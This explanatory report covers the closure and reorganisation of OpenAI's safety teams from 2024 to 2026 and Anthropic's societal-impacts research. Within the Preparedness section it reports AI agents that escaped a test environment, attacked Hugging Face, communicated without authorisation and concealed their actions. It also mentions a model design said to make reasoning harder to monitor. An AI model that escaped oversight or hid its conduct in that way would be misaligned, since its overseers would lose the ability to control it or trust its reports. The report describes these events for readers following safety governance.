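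## Why did OpenAI close its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024?

Unlike the AI ethics teams that Twitter and Meta closed, the two teams OpenAI closed in 2024 worked largely on AI safety. It closed Superalignment in May and AGI Readiness in October. Each time, the team's leaders left and OpenAI spread the remaining members across the company. Former employees have described Superalignment's troubles in detail, but OpenAI has said much less about why it closed either team.

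### An automated alignment researcher in four years

Companies usually teach a chatbot to behave by having people rate its answers. This stops working once a model does things that people can't judge, such as writing proofs that nobody can follow. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that nobody had a way to steer an AI system much smarter than people. They thought such a system could arrive within the decade and gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems.

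Sutskever was OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Leike was its head of alignment. Most of Leike's existing team joined the Superalignment team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge amount of computing power. The team would use AI to help people judge the work of other AI systems. It would search the resulting model for bad behaviour and inspect its internal workings. As a final test, it would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI described this as an addition to its work on the safety of ChatGPT and on ethical problems such as bias and economic disruption.

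In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the money as a "real and meaningful commitment" but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

### Training GPT-4 on a weaker model's answers

In the team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues tested whether a weak supervisor could bring out the full abilities of a stronger model. They had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

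The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They trained one copy of a large model on those flawed labels and another on correct answers. If the small model scored 60% and the large model trained on correct answers scored 80%, a score of 70% for the large model trained on flawed labels would mean it had recovered half of the gap.

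The large models generally did better than their teachers. On a set of 22 language tasks, the largest student with the smallest teacher recovered about a quarter of the gap. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to favour the student's own confident answers over its teacher's, it recovered nearly 80%. GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5.

The result was much weaker when the task was predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, which is closer to real alignment work. Simple training usually recovered about a tenth of the gap on that task. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison with superhuman AI is also imperfect. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, and a superhuman model might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. The paper was a promising start, and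 the team had given itself another three and a half years to solve the problem.

More of the team's work appeared after it closed. In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour, Tillman and colleagues published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which describes a method for breaking GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, some of which matched recognisable concepts.

### Two resignations and a reply

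Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. On 15 May Leike posted only "I resigned". Two days later he explained that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

In a thread quoted at length in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that at OpenAI, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He wanted the company to put far more effort into security, monitoring, alignment, societal impact and other subjects, including work usually counted as AI ethics.

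OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company, according to Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Wired reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's summary, *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*.

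Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied on 18 May. They thanked Leike and listed what OpenAI had done for safety, including its work on the GPT-4 release and its Preparedness Framework for assessing catastrophic risks. They wrote that OpenAI did not yet know when its future systems would be safe enough to release and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They called for a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and promised more safety research "targeting different timescales".

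Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprinted Altman and Brockman's whole statement. The statement contains nothing about computing power, which was Leike's most specific complaint, or about why OpenAI closed his team.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee later that month and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the board. Such a committee could improve how OpenAI checks its models, but it could not take over the research of 25 people.

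### A fifth of what, and by when?

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with Superalignment, who all said that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had an ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the sources said that managers routinely refused the team's requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. OODA Loop summarised a similar account from a member of the team, who said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

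OpenAI's wording makes it harder to establish whether the company broke its promise. It offered "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" fix the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company later doubled its computing power, that amount would be a tenth of the new total. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", which made the promise sound as though it would grow with the company.

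The timing is also unclear. Suppose the machines OpenAI had secured could do 100 units of work a year. The 20% could mean 20 units every year, or 20 units in total over four years, which would be 5 a year if spread evenly. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team which reading was right, and that OpenAI could even have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

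According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received about 1% to 2% of compute, on the oldest hardware. If this is a share of the July 2023 total, it falls well short of the first two readings of the promise but fits the third. It would be very generous to assume that OpenAI meant the third. Leike had advertised the promise by writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", and anyone who joined the team on that basis would hardly have expected 1%.

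OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem, not exclusively to the team. Leike and Sutskever called Superalignment the company's "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore keep its literal promise without the team, and it has until July 2027 to do so. As far as is known, it has not published a running total of the computing power used. The fairest conclusion is that OpenAI gave Superalignment less support than its announcement led people to expect, but that the promise itself was too vague for outsiders to check.

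Kahn's sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge their motives. But they also had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he was having it fixed.

### Thirty people, then sixteen

The most widely quoted figure for the loss of safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. He said that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by that August, a loss of nearly half (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

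Kokotajlo made this count himself four months after he left, so he presumably relied in part on friends who still worked at OpenAI. It isn't clear which jobs he included. Superalignment alone had about 25 members when it closed, so his count could include only a few people from other teams, and his definition was probably narrow. No comparable figure exists for the rest of OpenAI's researchers, whom rival companies were also trying to hire.

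Goldman named eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike, three of whom had worked on the weak-to-strong paper. Sutskever and Leike had worked on it too, so at least five of its 12 authors had left by the end of August. Schulman had also left, about three months after taking over the research.

Kokotajlo thought the departures were "just people sort of individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout. He said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

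### AGI Readiness

AGI Readiness was a policy team. Its head, Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the rest of the world were ready to manage increasingly powerful AI. An earlier team under Brundage had started OpenAI's programme of testing by outside experts and led the work on its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested for them.

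The AGI Readiness team worked on both AI ethics and AI safety. Team member Rosie Campbell said it was especially worried about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Until shortly before it closed, the team also included a group of economists led by Pamela Mishkin.

On 23 October 2024 Brundage announced that he would leave two days later, after more than six years at the company, according to Fortune (2024). He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he was leaving because he had too little time for research he thought important, because outsiders were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from someone with a financial stake in the industry, and because he had already told the executives and the board most of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

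Brundage and Kokotajlo also agreed that publishing research at OpenAI had become difficult. Brundage, who had helped write the company's publication rules, thought some restrictions were reasonable but that they had become too tight for him. Kokotajlo was much harsher. He described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what could be published. Brundage's account is more persuasive on the difficulty of publishing because he was otherwise friendly to the company and encouraged people to work there in the same post.

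Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage* page.

The economists moved as a group to work under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members went to various teams, and Brundage helped transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team that OpenAI closed in February 2026. An employee later resigned, alleging that the economic research was drifting into advocacy for AI, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work on AI's effects, including the disruption it caused. Briefly is a news aggregator, and its summary does not connect the alleged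 drift to the transfer.

Campbell's experience is better documented, because she described it in court in May 2026. She testified that OpenAI had let the team's members look for other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw no chance to concentrate on the work she cared about. She also said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products over the years. Elon Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness in his suit against OpenAI. The court later dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony places the end of Superalignment in late 2024, which is almost certainly a mistake, given how many outlets reported it in May 2024.

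### Resources, the board or the research plan?

The conflict over resources is the best-supported explanation for Leike's resignation. He described it under his own name, and Kahn's sources added details of who refused which requests. There is no comparison with other teams, however. Chips were scarce, and if managers turned down most requests for extra computing power, the refusals would be weak evidence of their opinion of safety research. But Superalignment was the only team to which OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power.

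The board crisis of November 2023 helps explain why the conflict got worse. Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss Altman and told him so. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. Kahn's sources said he never came back to work and no longer helped direct Superalignment, although others reported that he led it remotely. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its computing budget.

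Five sources told Kahn that the shortages got worse after the crisis, while another said the team had faced them from the start. Both accounts could be right if the team was already short of chips and then lost its best advocate. Lawfare also linked the departures to the crisis, noting that the old board had doubted whether Altman would be candid with it about safety. Kokotajlo said the crisis "sealed the deal" for him, but he had already been thinking of leaving.

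There is also a respectable case for merging the research into other teams. Altman and Brockman argued in their statement that OpenAI would learn to make AI safe by testing real systems closely, and researchers can do that more easily when they work beside the people building them. They also named scalable oversight, one of Superalignment's main subjects, as a hard problem that still needed solving. Anyone who shared Mowshowitz's doubts about the original plan might have welcomed OpenAI trying another. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* raised the possibility that OpenAI had decided it had overestimated the danger. Tech Brew reported that Altman later told the New Yorker his "vibes" were out of step with much traditional work on AI safety, so there may well have been a real disagreement about research.

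But there is no public sign that OpenAI reviewed the plan's results before it closed the team. It acted within days of the leaders' resignations, less than a quarter of the way into a four-year programme, and after giving the team too little computing power to test its more ambitious ideas. That would be strange timing for a scientific decision, and OpenAI published no scientific reasoning for the merger. The leaders probably left because of the dispute over resources, which the board crisis made worse, though scientific arguments may have influenced where OpenAI moved the rest of the team.

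This explanation does not apply to AGI Readiness. A policy team needs few chips, and Brundage did not complain about his budget or blame the board crisis. He thought recent additions to the board were a step in the right direction, whereas Campbell had worried that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. Brundage chose to leave for reasons that would have applied at almost any AI company. Those reasons explain why OpenAI needed a new adviser on AGI readiness, but not why it broke up the team that had supported him.

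## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams in 2025 and 2026?

OpenAI kept reorganising its safety teams after it closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness in 2024. Over the next two years it moved one team into a larger research group, dissolved another, put its safety teams under a vice-president who is also responsible for research, and divided the testing for catastrophic risks among several leaders. In the autumn of 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers. People disagree about whether OpenAI's Preparedness team still exists and why it dismissed the researchers, but hardly anyone contests the dates or the reporting lines.

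### ChatGPT's personality and the economists

The Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, shaped how ChatGPT talks to people. They worked on political bias in its answers and on sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users whatever they say. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had moved them into Post Training, the larger group that refines models after their initial training. Joanne Jang, the team's founder, went to start a new unit at OpenAI that would invent other ways of working with AI.

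Chen wanted the team's work closer to the development of the models. That makes sense for work on sycophancy, because a model learns much of it in post-training, from people's ratings of its answers. But people often rate flattery highly, so a group that wants a popular model has a reason to leave some of it in. There is no good public evidence on whether the 14 researchers could still argue for a less agreeable ChatGPT, which depended largely on their new manager, Max Schwarzer.

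Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's team of economists late in 2025 over what he saw as a drift into advocacy for AI. He also accused the company of holding back unwelcome findings. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, sources told Wired that at least one other member had also left in recent months. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's concerns in an internal message. He wrote that he did not want staff to avoid hard subjects, but that because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes."

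Kwon may have meant only that OpenAI should fix the problems it finds. But his message also fits Cunningham's complaint fairly well, since a company that feels responsible for the effects of its research has a reason to be careful about which results it publishes. OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. That doesn't answer the complaint, because a larger team can still publish fewer papers with inconvenient findings. Still, two departures are weak evidence of a policy, and a list of papers that OpenAI had refused to release would be much stronger.

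### Mission Alignment was not an alignment team

Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024, the same day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two senior researchers said they were leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved all seven of the team's employees to other teams in the preceding weeks and given Achiam the title of chief futurist. OpenAI told TechCrunch that the change was a routine reorganisation. Achiam has since left the company.

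The team's name misled people. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Nothing in Platformer's account suggests that OpenAI had stopped any technical safety work, though a reader could easily have concluded that from Çıtak's headline, which called it the team responsible for "AGI mission safety". The team had seven people, less than a third as many as Superalignment had when it closed.

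The closure still left some projects without a team for the second time in about 16 months. Miles Brundage had helped move them from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment in October 2024. It is unclear who, if anyone, took them over after Mission Alignment closed.

OpenAI also lost individual safety staff that winter. In *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, Brandom (2026) cited a Verge report that Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead, had left. Vallone had worked on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. Brandom also wrote that Anthropic was continuing to draw alignment researchers away from OpenAI.

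In February a researcher resigned over OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate people. The same week the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed the coming release of AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and she called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The order of events in the Journal's account doesn't establish why she was fired, and the evidence behind OpenAI's accusation is not public.

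### One vice-president for research and safety

The largest change came in July 2026, when Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Wired, which first reported the change on 10 July, also reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving.

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. According to Stan, Heidecke's responsibilities included alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities and rule-based rewards, which train a model by scoring its answers against written rules. So the job already combined several kinds of AI safety before the merger. It is not known whether he left because of the new structure or whether OpenAI designed the structure around his departure.

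Reporters differed slightly on what would happen to his job. Jackson Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, wrote that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role. Stan reported that the role would continue, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. Stan's version fits later events better, since in August an OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety". The spokesperson left out "interim", perhaps because OpenAI had given her the job permanently, or perhaps just to shorten the title.

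The merger allows Glaese to settle disagreements between safety and research alone. Suppose that Jain's staff want two more weeks to test a model and the researchers who trained it want to release it on Monday. If safety and research had separate heads, the disagreement would go to an executive above both of them. Glaese may settle it well, and her authority over both groups lets her order researchers to make time for a test, which a separate head of safety could only request. But her superiors may never learn that anyone objected.

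The practical difference may be smaller than this example suggests. By Stan's count, the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research executive. OpenAI's safety staff were hardly independent in June 2026, and the merger made it explicit that the company did not intend to change that.

### Is there still a Preparedness team?

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in October 2023, three months after it announced Superalignment. Unlike Superalignment, Preparedness tested models OpenAI was about to release and designed ways to contain the dangers it found. Its original list of dangers included persuasion, hacking, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves without help. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the main list to three: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds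 up AI research.

Under the 2025 rules, the testers compare each model with two thresholds. A model counts as "High" if it could make an existing route to severe harm much easier, for instance by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model counts as "Critical" if it could open a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards while the model is still in development.

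The team had trouble keeping a leader. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 and stepped down the following spring. He announced that he was now an intern in a group that applied AI to healthcare, and was writing code again after 11 years.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given responsibility for subjects such as biology and hacking to senior people in existing teams. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and other articles repeated the story. On 18 August a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement, who all reported to Jain.

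Constantin (2026) added this reply to the top of *OpenAI preparedness team*, which had treated the closure as a fact, and admitted that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts barely conflict. Both have separate people in charge of separate risks and imply that the testing continues, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI added little except that the leaders share a boss. The two sides therefore disagree about a word, and neither has given the facts needed to judge whether it fits.

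The Financial Times report that Preparedness was "disbanded" was probably right if the word means that the team no longer has its own head, budget and agenda. OpenAI named three subject leaders and the head of safety but no head of Preparedness, which Jain leads only as part of her responsibility for all of safety systems. However, OpenAI might still have a Preparedness group with three sections, a shared budget and a weekly meeting, in which case it would be fairer to say that the team lost its leader. The report did not claim that OpenAI had stopped testing for catastrophic risks, which would have been wrong.

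The answer depends on whether the junior testers report to a Preparedness manager or to managers in three different teams. It also depends on whether anyone below Jain compares results from all three subjects before a launch, and whether that person could ask for more time.

Comparing the results matters because dangers can combine. For example, a model might be able to break into poorly defended servers, and to run small AI experiments if given computers. The hacking leader and the self-improvement leader might each rate it just under the High threshold. Someone who read both assessments would want to know whether the model could break into servers and use them to run unapproved experiments, but neither specialist is responsible for asking that.

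In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had an incident that involved more than one subject. Its AI agents escaped from a test environment, attacked the software company Hugging Face, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Constantin argued that the timing mattered most, because OpenAI divided up the team within weeks of the attack, and that no single team now had a complete view.

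The timing looks bad but doesn't show that OpenAI wanted weaker tests. The change also came about three weeks after Glaese took over the safety teams, and new vice-presidents often reorganize the groups under them. The reported reason was streamlining before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Constantin's second point is stronger, though the teams' shared reporting line to Jain weakens it a little, since she can see all of their work if she has time.

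### The head of ethics leaves

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, also left that summer. The Financial Times reported her departure, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* described it on 11 August as the latest in a string of exits by safety leaders.

That description treats two kinds of work as one. The three subjects OpenAI named in its statement about Preparedness all concern catastrophic risks, and a tester working on them would have no reason to ask whether ChatGPT treats some users worse than others. Other people at OpenAI may well ask that. But Bakalar held the senior post with ethics in its title, and it is unclear whether the company has filled it again or whether she had staff who stayed. A company that relies on one senior person for ethics can lose much of that work when the person resigns, without announcing a reorganisation.

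### Three dismissals after an outside investigation

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two outside organisations examine its internal records: METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On 12 September Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access to the company.

Less than three weeks later, on 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI confirmed the dismissals that day. It told CBS News that its investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers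 it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Each posted an account on X a week later. OpenAI gave a single explanation, but their accounts differ from one another.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
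| Balesni | Research on monitoring models; also worked on the investigation | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake "within minutes" |

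Wang added that she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but that it had not. Korbak said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

On 8 October the researchers also published a four-page joint letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and CNBC, lists the letter's addressees as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The researchers wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and executives had supported his work.

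They also denied a separate leak to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. Monitoring was Balesni's subject. Safety staff check advanced models partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, so a design that puts less of that reasoning into words would take away one of their better methods. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring, to go ahead with its plan to place outside auditors inside the company, and to keep letting its researchers talk freely with others in the field.

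OpenAI said it agreed with all of this. It gave reporters an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader praised the three researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The next day the company said publicly that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026).

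OpenAI has been vague about what the dismissed researchers did. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of its case against them. When TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, it got no direct answer. Korbak says OpenAI also kept the details from the researchers themselves. The legitimate privacy and legal concerns that often stop employers from discussing dismissals don't explain that. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the researchers with its specific concerns, but he predicted that it would not, because he thought the stated reason was a pretext.

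Some circumstantial evidence supports the suspicion of retaliation. All three had posted in September about safety or about slowing the development of the most advanced AI, according to CNBC, and Wang had coined the word "pacing" for that idea. But in July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown. If OpenAI wanted to punish people for that opinion, it could have chosen many others. The closer connection, at least for Korbak and Balesni, is with METR.

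Korbak believed he was acting within OpenAI's rules, and Balesni removed what he considered sensitive, but a company can reasonably object if an employee makes that judgement alone. The researchers wrote that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation. If so, an honest employee and an honest manager could easily have disagreed about what METR was allowed to see. The main question would then be whether OpenAI should have dismissed people for misjudging rules it was still writing, rather than whether someone broke a rule. Wang's case would need a different explanation, since she says it had nothing to do with METR.

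As with Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell, outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the relevant documents, which here would be the written policy, the agreement with METR and the messages that Korbak and Balesni sent. No outside reviewer is known to have seen all of them.

The dismissals could change how the remaining staff behave even if OpenAI's charges are accurate. A researcher who does not know what her former colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious response is to say less to everyone outside the company. The three wrote that former colleagues were already afraid to speak and to work as they had before. They are not neutral witnesses, and OpenAI disputes that it punishes people for speaking up. Still, the company could reduce the fear fairly easily by publishing the rules for talking to evaluators.

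They also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to bringing in evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

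## How does Anthropic organise societal-impacts research alongside its safety work?

While OpenAI was dividing and merging its safety teams, Anthropic kept its small Societal Impacts team, which studies Claude's effects on people. In March 2026 the company combined this team, its economists and a group of safety testers into one group led by a co-founder. Its alignment and interpretability researchers stayed in separate teams.

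### Nine people in a company of 2,000

Deep Ganguli, a former research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, started Societal Impacts on his own when Anthropic was only a research laboratory. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former policy director of OpenAI, recruited him to help make sure that AI "interacts positively with people". Esin Durmus joined in February 2023, a month before Claude's launch. By December 2025, the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000, according to Field's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025).

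Field's profile in The Verge is the fullest outside account of the team. Anthropic's press officers stayed with her throughout her visit and would not let her see the team's desks, so she relied heavily on what the members chose to tell her.

The team seems to choose most of its own questions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, once messaged Ganguli to suggest studying the economic effects of AI, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do it. The project became the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude for work. His message also suggests that he wasn't following the team's work closely. Ganguli did not speak to Amodei regularly, though he met Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, every month.

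Durmus told Field that her team worked most with the policy, alignment and safeguards teams, the last being Anthropic's name for trust and safety. Late in 2024 Societal Impacts built software to test whether Claude would help people interfere with elections, and ran the tests periodically. The safety staff used the results to decide what to work on first. This fits the definition of cooperation well, because the researchers designed the measurements and the safety staff kept control of their own priorities. The two groups sat a few rows apart, which probably helped them work together.

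### Sorting a million conversations

Once the public began using Claude, the team had no good way of knowing what people were using it for. Reading people's conversations would have invaded their privacy, and there were far too many to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses Claude to sort the conversations.

Clio first has a model summarise each conversation while leaving out private details. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, giving similar summaries similar numbers, and uses these to group them. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see the groups but not the conversations. Sorting 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

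To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. However, the design does not mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from systems like it.

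The main study covered a million conversations with users of Claude's free and Pro versions. More than 10% were about building websites and mobile apps. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about care for elderly people. Smaller groups of users asked Claude to interpret dreams or run games of Dungeons & Dragons.

Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules. When it does, it switches off two of the privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised employees can then trace results to individual accounts. They found a network of accounts that was using Claude to produce search-engine spam. The network broke the rules even though no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

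Tamkin and colleagues then used Clio to look for mistakes by the company's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. They had a Claude model score conversations from 1 to 5 for how worrying they seemed, and compared the average score for each group of conversations with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers flagged only 31% of a group of unrestricted role-play conversations on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged conversations in which people wanted help with their CVs or listed the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

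Claude may have refused in the other 69%, so the 31% doesn't mean that it produced harmful text there. Tamkin and colleagues also treated the Claude model's scores as correct, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been the scorer's. They acknowledged a more basic limit, that Clio can show what people ask Claude for but not what they do with the answers.

### Which values does Claude express?

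In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied which values Claude's answers favour on questions such as whether to take a safe job or an interesting one. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a model to select the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values in each one. If Claude encouraged an unhappy employee to reshape their role, for example, the label might be "personal agency".

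The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Most of the others were rare and depended on the subject.

To measure that dependence, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value and a task appeared in the same conversation with how often they would have if they were unrelated. Suppose that 10,000 conversations include 200 requests for relationship advice and 100 answers that express "healthy boundaries". If the two were unrelated, about two conversations (200 × 100 / 10,000) would have both. If 40 do, the excess is 38. Dividing that by the typical size of a chance difference, about 1.4 here, gives a score of roughly 27. The actual score for "historical accuracy" in answers about controversial historical events was 24.55, which is far too high to be chance.

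In a study of the values Claude expresses, Claude usually supported users' values. It strongly resisted them in 3.0% of the conversations, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. A few rare, undesirable values in Claude's own answers suggested possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its training. The researchers passed these cases to the safety teams as leads for work on misuse.

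Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the value labels they checked. This is reassuring, but agreeing with a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one independently. The label "transparency" also doesn't mean that an answer was honest. The study did not test whether Claude treats different people equally, which would require sending it matched requests that differed only in, say, the user's apparent race, and comparing the answers.

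### The Anthropic Institute

On 11 March 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). It combined Societal Impacts with Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what Claude can do in areas such as hacking. Clark leads the institute as head of public benefit.

The Institute's red team works on AI safety, while its economists study jobs and inequality, which are closer to AI ethics. One person therefore leads both kinds of work, whereas the Google centre that Marian Croak ran was for ethics, fairness and accessibility teams. The Institute also put Ganguli's team under a co-founder, which probably gave the team a stronger advocate than it had in 2025.

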